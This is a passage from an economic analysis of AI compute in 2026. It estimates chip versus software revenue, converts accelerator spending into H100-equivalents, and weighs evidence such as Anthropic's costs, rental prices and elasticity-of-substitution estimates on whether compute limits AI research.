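SaaStr also argues that AI models and platforms pull up the average, leaving ordinary business programs growing well below 14.6 percent. Gartner (2026) expects spending on AI models and platforms to rise from $39 billion to $64 billion, but excluding them lowers forecast software growth for 2026 only from 15.2 percent to 13.6 percent. Ordinary software may still be weak, but evidence of that would have to come from price increases or from AI features in existing programs.

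Price changes matter more for chips, since memory prices more than doubled in the 12 months to October. If memory cost exactly twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, then at 2025 prices 2026 memory sales would be about $512 billion and all chip sales $1,292 billion. Removing a 9 percent rise in software prices gives software sales of $1,343 billion and a chip-to-software ratio of 0.96. If software prices had not risen at all, the ratio would be 0.88. The adjustment is crude, because a 12-month price change isn't the same as the change between two yearly averages, and because newer memory is faster. It also assumes that the prices of other chips stayed the same. But memory sales more than quadrupled, and factories could hardly have doubled their output in a year, so memory prices probably rose by more than this and the ratio at 2025 prices was probably lower. Measured by what customers got, software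 was probably still the larger industry in 2026.

### Value added, profit and stock-market value

Higher prices do affect what each industry earns. When a memory maker doubles its price, its costs barely change, so nearly all the extra revenue becomes value added and profit. A software publisher that adds an AI assistant, however, has to pay for the computing it uses.

Neither Gartner nor WSTS publishes value added, so any comparison needs assumptions. Suppose that half of the chip industry's 2025 revenue went to outside suppliers (not counting foundries, which belong to the industry), and that memory makers' supplies cost them 50 percent more in 2026. Memory makers would then pay suppliers about $170 billion in 2026 and keep $850 billion as value added, and the rest of the industry would keep $390 billion. To match that $1,240 billion total, software companies would have to keep 85 cents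 of every dollar that customers spend, which seems unlikely given what they pay for hosting, marketing and, increasingly, models. On the same assumption for 2025, chips produced about $400 billion of value added, and software companies needed to keep only 31 cents per dollar to match it. Chips therefore probably overtake software in value added as well as in sales, in both cases because of memory prices.

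A comparison of profits supports the same conclusion, though only for the largest companies. Nvidia's operating income is about two-thirds of its revenue. Microsoft, the largest software seller, had operating income of $128.5 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025, or 46 percent of revenue, including its cloud business. Software publishers employ many programmers and salespeople relative to their revenue, which helps keep their margins below Nvidia's. Both companies are much more profitable than their industries, so the gap between their margins isn't a reliable measure of the gap between the industries. OpenAI lost about $21 billion in 2025, which lowers the software industry's profit, while its spending raises the chip industry's.

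Stock-market value is the least useful of the three measures. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon sell software, rent out computers and design accelerators, so they can't sensibly be assigned to one industry. Share prices also depend on profits that investors expect many years from now. Lykkegaard, who covers the European software market at the research firm IDC, says the market value of subscription software companies collapsed in the six months to about April 2026, even though the companies showed solid signs of growth. Spending on software was rising by about 15 percent a year at the time, so the fall must have reflected investors' fears about the companies' future.

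## How much computing power the chip money buys

Chip sales overtook software sales in 2026 because memory sales rose about 345 percent. But higher prices can raise revenue without adding any computing power. To estimate compute from chip revenue, an analyst has to adjust for price changes, exclude the chips that go into phones and cars, and work out how much computing power the remaining dollars buy.

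### Splitting memory's growth into price and quantity

On WSTS's figures, memory sales grow by a factor of 4.45 in 2026, from $230 billion in 2025. That factor is the growth factor for price multiplied by the growth factor for quantity, so an estimate of one gives the other.

In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that the price of DRAM would rise 125 percent in 2026 and that of NAND flash 234 percent. DRAM is the fast working memory of a computer, and HBM is a kind of DRAM. NAND flash is slower and keeps its contents when the power is off. Combining the two price rises requires their shares of the market. The growth rates in IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (2026) imply that DRAM brought in about $151 billion in 2025 and NAND $73 billion, so DRAM was about two-thirds of the total:

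(0.67 × 2.25) + (0.33 × 3.34) ≈ 2.6

At the time, Gartner expected memory revenue to grow by a factor of 2.93. Dividing that by 2.6 gives 1.12, or about 12 percent more memory.

Revenue forecasts have risen a great deal since then. Gartner raised its forecast for memory sales from $633 billion in April to $837 billion in August, and WSTS raised its forecast from just over $800 billion in June to $1,023 billion in December. Memory makers can't build factories that quickly, and IDC expected no meaningful new supply of HBM before late 2026, so nearly all of the upward revision must come from higher prices. The table shows what different assumptions imply for the full factor of 4.45.

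| Assumption for 2026 | Quantity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity grows as the April figures implied | × 1.12 | × 3.96 |
| Quantity grows 25 percent | × 1.25 | × 3.56 |
| Prices rise only as forecast in April | × 1.71 | × 2.6 |

The last row would require 71 percent more memory in one year, which is not believable. In the first row, the extra memory would have cost about $28 billion at 2025 prices, while sales rise by $793 billion. If other chips cost the same as before, the whole chip industry would then have grown about 31 percent at 2025 prices instead of 127 percent. The chip-to-software ratio for 2026 would be between 0.71 and 0.77 instead of 1.23, depending on how much software prices rose.

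Part of the price increase comes from a change in what customers buy. HBM costs several times as much per bit as standard DRAM, according to IDC. If it costs five times as much and its share of the bits sold goes from 5 to 10 percent, the average price per bit rises 17 percent, even though neither product has become more expensive. That is a small part of the near quadrupling in price.

### From dollars to compute

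The conversion has four factors:

New compute = chip revenue × AI data centers' share × accelerators' share of that × compute per dollar

Stock at year's end = stock at the start − retired chips + new compute

Gartner expects AI data centers' share of chip revenue to rise from 36.5 percent in 2026 to more than 53 percent by 2030. IDC forecasts a similar share for data centers, 37 percent in 2026 and nearly half by 2030. But IDC counts chips for all data centers, including those that do no AI work, so its figure for AI alone must be lower than Gartner's.

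Besides accelerators, an AI data center buys ordinary processors, networking chips and a lot of memory. IDC expects $477.1 billion of data-center chip sales in 2026, with $281 billion (59 percent) going to accelerators, processors and networking chips combined and nearly all the rest to memory.

**Compute per dollar.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. AI companies now widely use the 8-bit format, which stores numbers at low precision. Most of the prices below come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and the GB200's speed is from Nvidia's specifications.

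| Accelerator | Price per chip | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, in 2025 | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia B200 in a GB200 system | about $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,900 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,000 |

Google's and Amazon's chips look far cheaper because they are captive. The TPU price is what Google pays Broadcom, the chip company that arranges production, and the Trainium2 price is Amazon's own cost, so neither includes a margin like Nvidia's. When spending shifts from Nvidia to captive chips, a dollar buys more compute even if no chip has improved.

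### Why price indexes disagree

*How chips got to $1T* (Hutcheson, TechInsights, 2026) finds that chip sales grew 4.4 percent a year from 1995 to 2019 and 20.7 percent a year from 2019 to 2026. It attributes the acceleration to higher prices rather than to many more chips. For accelerators, a higher price per chip doesn't necessarily mean that computing power costs more, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

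A quality-adjusted price index corrects for this by tracking the cost of a fixed amount of performance. Statisticians often use a *matched-model* index, which follows the price of the same product over time. On Epoch AI's estimates, the average price of an H100 or H200 fell from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, about 9 percent a year. If buyers can switch to the GB200, the price of an H100-equivalent falls from $30,700 to $14,900 over the same two years, or 30 percent a year. A dollar buys 10 percent more compute each year by the matched-model method and 44 percent more by the H100-equivalent method.

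The matched-model index reflects the benefit of a new chip only if sellers cut the price of the old one to compete. In 2025 the older chips still sold for far more per operation than the new ones. Some buyers may have been unable to get enough new chips, and others may have cared about more than peak speed.

Buyers may also care about memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80. By Epoch AI's figures, the extra memory costs roughly $1,000 to make and would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual margin. Counting chips in H100-equivalents gives no credit for that memory, but a *hedonic* index would give some. It uses data on many products to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, then calculates how the price of a fixed bundle of features changes.

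Epoch AI's own estimates of growth in performance per dollar also vary. One is about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and late 2025, while *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a historical rate of around 30 percent. The 49 percent figure weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, adjusts for inflation, and starts in 2023, when H100s were scarce and expensive. Over five years, growth of 30 percent a year multiplies compute per dollar by 3.7, and 49 percent multiplies it by 7.3.

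Other measures use different kinds of performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and slower than what AI developers mostly use, so it can miss gains from chips that specialize in low precision. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how well the world's AI chips can run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. For a company whose main cost is serving customers, spending on better memory buys useful performance that H100-equivalents don't count.

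### The calculation for 2025 and 2026

Nvidia reported compute revenue of $111.0 billion for the nine months to October 2025, or $148 billion at an annual pace. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs and Amazon received about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips, which would have cost $4.4 billion. Together these come to $164 billion, or 20 percent of the chip industry's revenue. At the prices in the table above, using the GB200 price for all of Nvidia's sales, that buys 13 million H100-equivalents at an average of $12,700 each.

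The 2026 column uses Gartner's August forecast and IDC's 59 percent, with the average price lowered to reflect a year's improvement of either 30 or 49 percent in performance per dollar.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip revenue | $809 billion | $1,555 billion |
| Share spent on accelerators | 20% | 21.5% (36.5% × 59%) |
| Accelerator spending | $164 billion | $334 billion |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $12,700 | $8,500 to $9,800 |
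| New compute, H100-equivalents | 13 million | 34 to 39 million |
| New compute on Epoch AI's figures | 13 million | 33 million |

The bottom row is also derived. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the stock tripled during the year, so about 13 million were sold that year. The 2026 figure assumes that the compute sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the trend given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

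The match for 2025 is a weak test, because the prices and most of the spending figures are Epoch AI's. The total also leaves out AMD and Huawei, which supplied about 8 percent of new compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Adding them would bring it to about 14 million.

The 2026 comparison is more independent, and the calculation comes out up to a fifth higher than the trend. IDC's 59 percent includes ordinary processors and networking chips, which add nothing to the count, so including them makes the result too high. It probably also leaves out the HBM inside accelerators, which would make the result too low. But HBM was only about 9 percent of a B200's price on Epoch AI's cost estimate, while networking has made up 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue.

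Performance per dollar also probably rose by less than 49 percent in 2026. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October. If its compute sales grew 2.5-fold, in line with the market, a dollar bought about 23 percent more computing power. Nvidia was between chip generations for much of the year, and Epoch AI notes that it had recorded no sales of the new Rubin chips by the end of July.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that $334 billion is about right for accelerator spending. Its revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July, according to International Business Times' *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom* (2026), and $115.8 billion in the next quarter. If at least two-thirds of the revenue in those two quarters came from accelerators, as Epoch AI's breakdown of earlier years implies, Nvidia alone was selling them at a rate of more than $280 billion a year.

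The estimate is too sensitive to the choice of revenue total. Replacing Gartner's August forecast of $1,555 billion with WSTS's December estimate of $1,803 billion raises it to between 40 and 46 million H100-equivalents. Memory accounts for three-quarters of the difference between the two totals, mostly because of higher prices, so the conversion counts millions of accelerators that nobody made.

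### Chips sold and chips running

Adding 33 million H100-equivalents would bring the world's stock to about 53 million at the end of 2026, before subtracting retired chips. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, but this makes little difference when sales grow so fast. Its growth rates imply that the stock at the end of 2023 was about 1.8 million, so scrapping every chip sold by then would remove about 3 percent of the 2026 total.

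Installation delays matter much more. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. On the same trend, about 11 million would be sold in the last quarter of 2026 alone. With a one-quarter delay, those chips would not be running by the end of the year, which would leave about 42 million that were.

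The stock of computing capacity has also grown faster than the additions to it. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while quarterly additions have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock's average rate is higher because additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the stock was small. The stock tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its growth would continue to slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

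All of these figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals typically extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. It first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then reported 1.4 million. Its estimate for Nvidia was closer, at 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200) through October 2025, compared with the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced.

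### When a higher price buys no more compute

When demand grows faster than suppliers can raise output, prices rise, which is good evidence of scarcity. Higher prices may also lead to more compute later by making new factories worth building, but the extra money buyers pay this year doesn't get them any more compute.

Suppose the price of HBM doubles, adding $2,900 to the $6,400 cost of making a B200. If Nvidia passes on only the extra cost, the chip's price rises from about $32,000 to $34,900. If it keeps its percentage margin, the price rises to $46,500. The chip does no more operations than before, so a dollar buys 8 to 31 percent less compute, even though Nvidia and the memory maker both report higher sales.

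Demand for compute appears to be growing faster than supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices were about 30 percent higher than at the start of the year. Gartner expects no meaningful relief from high memory prices until late 2027. When those prices do fall, chip revenue could fall too, even in a year when the world adds more compute than ever.

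Counting physical components avoids the problem. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from projected HBM shipments rather than revenue, arguing that HBM supply limits how many accelerators companies can make. They calculate how many of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, the successors to the GB200's, those shipments could equip. Doubling the HBM price wouldn't change their answer, though slow data-center construction could delay when the chips come into use.

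## Why AI developers treat compute as their scarcest input

AI developers say they could use more accelerators than they can get. They use compute for training, experiments and inference, and they want more of it for a different reason in each case.

### Training

Training takes so much compute because researchers found a regular link between the compute that goes into a model and the quality of the result. They call this link a *scaling law*. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for which they trained models of many sizes and measured each one's *loss*, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

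loss = a constant ÷ (training compute)^0.05

Multiplying compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which lowers it by 11 percent. If the first run costs $10 million, the second costs $100 million and the third $1 billion.

The curve was smooth enough for developers to plan large investments around it. But each improvement takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so developers never have enough. Small falls in loss can bring large practical gains. OpenAI's GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2, and it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples.

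The law holds only if the model and its training text grow with the compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that Kaplan's team had recommended models too large for the amount of training text, and that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

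Text is one possible limit on AI progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its Llama 3 models that year on about 15 trillion tokens. Twenty times as much text would support 400 times the compute, which leaves a lot of room for growth, though the remaining text may be worse than what developers used first.

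Falling returns may matter sooner. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got more from extra training on a smaller model than from building a bigger one. Much of that extra training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as the compute for this training increases, and eventually levels off. Past that point, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer finds a better training method, a better starting model or harder problems.

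Developers have responded by changing how they use training compute, and they still want more of it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Developers may be wrong about the returns on this spending.

### Experiments

Developers can't tell from theory which research ideas will work, and an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. For example, the error that Hoffmann's team found came partly from a setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each training run, and correcting it took hundreds more training runs.

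Suppose a final training run takes 1 million chip-days (10,000 chips for 100 days). Before that run, a laboratory tests 300 ideas, each at 1 percent of the final scale, which takes 3 million chip-days. It then tests the ten best at 10 percent and runs two rehearsals at half scale, and each of these stages takes another million. The work before the final run uses 5 million chip-days, so the final run accounts for a sixth of the total, in line with the shares of spending that Denain and Wu found.

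The tests take 100 days with 50,000 chips and 200 days with 25,000. Hiring more researchers would add ideas to the list without making any test run faster, which is the strongest reason for thinking that compute sets the pace of research. But better researchers could shorten the list. If they could reject half of the 300 ideas without testing them, they would save 1.5 million chip-days.

### Inference

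A software company can sell one more copy of an ordinary program at almost no cost, but an AI developer needs additional compute for every answer. The model produces text one token at a time and uses its parameters again for each token.

The parameters have to move from memory to the logic chip each time the model generates a token, which is why fast memory matters so much. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can read a model with 50 billion parameters, stored in 50 gigabytes, about 67 times a second and give one user at most 67 tokens in that time. Each pass can serve many users at once, but the chip also has to store every conversation. If each conversation takes one gigabyte, the H100's remaining 30 gigabytes hold 30 of them, and a thirty-first user needs another chip or has to wait.

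Engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens from a chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 percent to more than 70 percent, according to R&D World. That would mean the inference cost of $100 of sales had fallen from $62 to less than $30.

Anthropic's own figures suggest an even lower cost. If serving customers took less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, serving them cost at most 18 cents per dollar of sales. So Anthropic could serve many more customers at a profit if it could get the chips.

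### The share of cost

The first test of a binding input is how much a company spends on it, because a company that spends well puts the most money into the inputs that matter most to its progress. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists Anthropic's main operating expenses for the first half of 2026. The "other" line is the remainder.

| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $ billion | Share |
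|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 53% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 | 19% |
| Personnel | 3.15 | 19% |
| Other | 1.7 | 10% |
| Total | 17.0 | 100% |

Compute cost 2.8 times as much as staff, but the test compares only research compute with researchers' pay. Downing reports that most of the compute went to research, so research compute cost at least $4.5 billion. If a third of the compute went to customers and the rest to research, it cost about $6 billion. Personnel costs presumably include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. The ratio would be 1.4 if research compute cost $4.5 billion and every employee were a researcher, and 3.8 if it cost $6 billion and researchers earned half of the pay. By this test, 1 percent more compute speeds Anthropic's research between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much as 1 percent more researchers.

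The lower end may still be too high, because of how companies account for shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts stock-based pay at $2.2 billion for the half-year and headcount at about 5,300. Most of that pay must be in the personnel line, since the "other" line is too small to hold it. Accountants generally value such shares at their price on the day the company grants them. Anthropic's value has risen very quickly, so the shares are probably worth far more to employees than the accounts show. A new recruit who expects similar gains might accept less cash, but a rival trying to hire an existing researcher would have to match those gains.

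Compute spending is growing faster than staff numbers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The forum post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that the number of employees grows 2.4-fold a year at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI. Together, these figures imply that compute spending per employee grows about 1.7-fold a year at Anthropic and 1.5-fold at OpenAI.

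However, Anthropic's stock-based pay also rose nearly eightfold in a year, from $286 million in the first half of 2025, while its compute spending rose 3.8-fold from the $2.3 billion that EconoTimes reports. Compute's share of operating expenses fell from about 71 percent to 53 percent. Part of that fall is unrelated to research, because it comes from sales costs that rose along with revenue. Still, the figures don't show compute taking an ever larger share of the budget.

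Compute's share of Anthropic's operating expenses rose again in the third quarter, to about 57 percent. Epoch AI puts the company's compute spending for the quarter at nearly $10 billion, up from $5.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, compute's share would have been about 64 percent.

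Other developers spend in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that compute accounts for most of AI companies' expenses.

### Rationing

The second test is whether buyers pay more for an input when it runs short, or can't get it at any price. Franzen reports that Anthropic has told investors it sought more computing resources than cloud providers were willing to supply. In October dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) listed Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft among the providers that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from. Anthropic's spending therefore understates how much compute it wanted, whether or not these providers are keeping chips for their own products.

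Anthropic made up some of the shortfall in the third quarter by renting $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic doesn't disclose the premium. At 13 percent, the extra cost would equal the quarter's entire $567 million operating loss, and the real premium may well be higher.

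Developers also limit how much their customers can use their products. When users flooded ChatGPT with image requests in March 2025, OpenAI temporarily limited how many they could make, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's GPUs were melting. A few months later, Anthropic set weekly limits for Claude subscribers, which it said would affect fewer than 5 percent of users.

Usage limits are weaker evidence of a compute shortage than refusals by cloud companies. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee can use far more compute than the fee covers, so a developer might set a limit even if it had chips to spare. Temporary limits are stronger evidence because they come and go with demand.

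Developers can cut prices even when compute is scarce, though scarcity alone should push prices up. According to Nolan, Anthropic's price cuts on new models and its contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second. Competition is one reason for such cuts. Another is that a new model can need fewer chip-hours to produce a token, so the price of a token can fall while the price of a chip-hour rises.

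### Accelerator rents in 2026

Chip rents are the best price to watch because they change daily and cover chips of several ages. They rose for most of 2026 and began to fall in the autumn.

| Period in 2026 | What analysts measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | Hourly GPU rents (Epoch AI) | up about 30% |
| Late August to late November | B200 rents | up 48% |
| Mid-October to late November | B300 deals (Ornn index) | down 24% |
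| Early to late November | H200 deals (Ornn index) | down 16% |
| Early to late November | B200 deals (Ornn index) | down about 9% |
| November | B300 and GB300 contracts (SemiAnalysis) | down 10% |

Except for the last row, the figures from August onwards come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the rental market. Ornn's index tracks actual rental deals. The last row comes from 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on data from SemiAnalysis. The two sources report different falls in B300 rents partly because they cover different periods, and probably also because they track different kinds of contract.

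SpaceX, which rents out accelerators and builds its own AI models, made the most visible cut. In late November it lowered the hourly rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in small clusters from $15–$15.50 per chip to $10–$12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about that much, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*. The cut removed the premium that small renters had been paying for scarce chips.

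In the same week, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％* (2026). SpaceX is offering them to other tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, below the market rate of $6.53 at the time of the report. At $5, the cluster would cost $2.2 billion a year, or about 5 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic plans to replace short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity, for which it has signed very large contracts, so handing back old chips doesn't mean it wants less compute.

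Rents remain very high even after the falls. A chip that rents for $5 an hour brings in $43,800 over a year of constant use. An H200 sold for about $25,600 in 2025, so a year's rent exceeds the price of the chip. The owner also pays for the building, networking and electricity, but owners could not earn back the chip's price so quickly if there were plenty of spare chips. Renters seem to be short of chips that are already installed and running.

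SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply. For most of 2026, large buyers tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, so hardly anyone traded shorter leases, and the few deals gave a distorted price. Three sources of capacity then came to the short-term market. Nvidia is working with smaller cloud companies to bring more than 600 megawatts online, SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, and new American export rules have pushed about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, back onto the market. Buyers can now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300 chips for February 2027.

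*Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, rents are falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but still rising for some large, tightly connected clusters. Musk has an interest in high rents because SpaceX rents out GPUs. But SpaceX was cutting its rents on small clusters while trying to rent GB300 chips to run its Grok model, so that it could use one of its own data centers entirely for training. It therefore probably does see two separate markets. Large training runs need tightly connected clusters, so the November falls in rents are weak evidence that compute has stopped limiting the leading developers. They are better evidence that smaller companies now have an easier time getting compute.

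### A large bill and a real limit

The main objection is that a company can spend heavily on something that isn't holding it back. In the earlier example, a laboratory has 100 researchers and 100,000 chips, and each researcher can use exactly 1,000 chips. If chips cost $10,000 a year each and researchers $2 million, compute is 83 percent of the budget, yet extra chips would sit idle. The cost share here reflects only prices and fixed proportions. The formula behind the first test doesn't apply, because it assumes that a laboratory can swap a little of one input for a little of the other.

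Defenders of the test reply that developers have a choice and keep choosing compute. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion renting chips short-term for the quarter, at a price it knew to be high, when it could have spent the money on people. It spent about $600,000 per employee in the first half of the year, and at that rate $5.0 billion would have paid nearly 17,000 people for the quarter, three times its staff.

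This reply is only partly convincing, because Anthropic could not have found and trained 17,000 good researchers in three months. Chips may simply be the input that money can buy fastest. If good researchers are scarcer than their pay suggests, their share of costs understates how much they matter.

Most of the increase in Anthropic's compute spending between the second and third quarters probably went to research or to higher chip prices, not to serving customers. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion. At 18 cents of compute per dollar of sales, serving the new business would have cost about $1 billion, but the compute bill rose by more than $4 billion. This estimate assumes that serving customers did not become much more expensive.

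Compute and research labor are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic warns in its amended filing that its models may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. When a laboratory rents chips for models that write code and run experiments, part of its compute bill pays for work that researchers used to do. The cost-share test then counts that work as compute, even though the laboratory could have hired people to do some of it.

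## Whether researchers and better algorithms can replace compute

A laboratory that can't get more chips can hire more researchers or look for algorithms that need less computation. If either could replace chips well, a chip shortage would slow AI progress only a little, however much developers spend on chips. The third test of a binding input is therefore what happens when a company adds more of one input and leaves the others unchanged.

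### The production function

Economists describe how inputs combine with a *production function*. The usual choice for this question has a constant *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how easily one input replaces another:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is research effort, the amount of useful research a laboratory does in a year.
- K is research compute, and L is research labor.
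- γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Labor gets the remaining weight.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution.

When σ is close to 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in the earlier example of a laboratory whose researchers can each use exactly 1,000 chips. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1, so a shortage of either one limits output, and substitutes when σ is above 1. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

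Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of compute and research labor, weighted equally, then multiplies its labor by ten without adding compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1. Compute contributes 0.5 × 1, labor contributes 0.5 × 0.1, and research effort rises to 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 times its starting level. The table gives the results for other elasticities and for larger increases in labor.

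| Research labor (compute unchanged) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| × 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| × 1,000 | 1 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, adding researchers alone can at most double the laboratory's output, and the first tenfold increase in researchers achieves most of that gain. With an elasticity of 2, output can grow without limit as researchers are added.

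The elasticity of substitution between compute and labor also determines which input becomes binding. Neither input was binding for the laboratory at first, since 1 percent more of either would have added 0.5 percent to its research. With ten times the labor and an elasticity of 0.5, 1 percent more compute adds 0.91 percent to research, while 1 percent more labor adds only 0.09 percent. At an elasticity of 2, 1 percent more compute adds 0.24 percent and 1 percent more labor adds 0.76 percent.

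### What developers' purchases imply

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for AI developers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They gathered data on OpenAI (2016 to 2024), Google's DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2023 and 2024), which they count as 27 company-years.

No developer ran an experiment for them, so they inferred σ from how companies responded to prices. A company that minimizes its costs will choose its inputs so that

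ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant

where w is the cost of a researcher and r is the price of a unit of compute. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, the company quadruples its compute per researcher when σ is 2, but raises it by only 41 percent when σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies.

Whitfill and Wu's data vary widely in quality. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years come from financial statements, and the rest from job advertisements and salary websites. Headcounts include staff who do no research. Compute prices are the rents that cloud companies charge for the GPUs each developer was probably using. The data on research compute are the weakest because no company publishes them. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research compute at one-third of its spending on training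 compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

They then fitted two models. In the *compute model*, K is simply the amount of research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That makes compute and labor strong substitutes. In the *experiments model*, what researchers need is tests at close to the scale of the best current models, so K gives way to the number of such tests that the research compute can pay for:

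E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x is how many times smaller than full scale a test can be while still teaching researchers what they need. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are enough, x is 1,000. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra tests.

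The models give different answers because compute became cheaper while tests became more expensive. Suppose that over a few years the price of compute halves, pay doubles, and the final training run grows to 20 times its old size. A test at 1 percent of full scale then costs ten times as much. Relative to pay, compute costs a quarter of what it did, and a test costs five times as much. Meanwhile, compute takes a growing share of the laboratory's budget. If the input is measured in compute, the laboratory is shifting its spending towards something that became cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. If it is measured in tests, the laboratory is spending more on something that became more expensive, which it would do only if people couldn't replace it.

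Whitfill and Wu checked whether the results survive other choices of data and method:

| Sample or method | Compute model | Experiments model |
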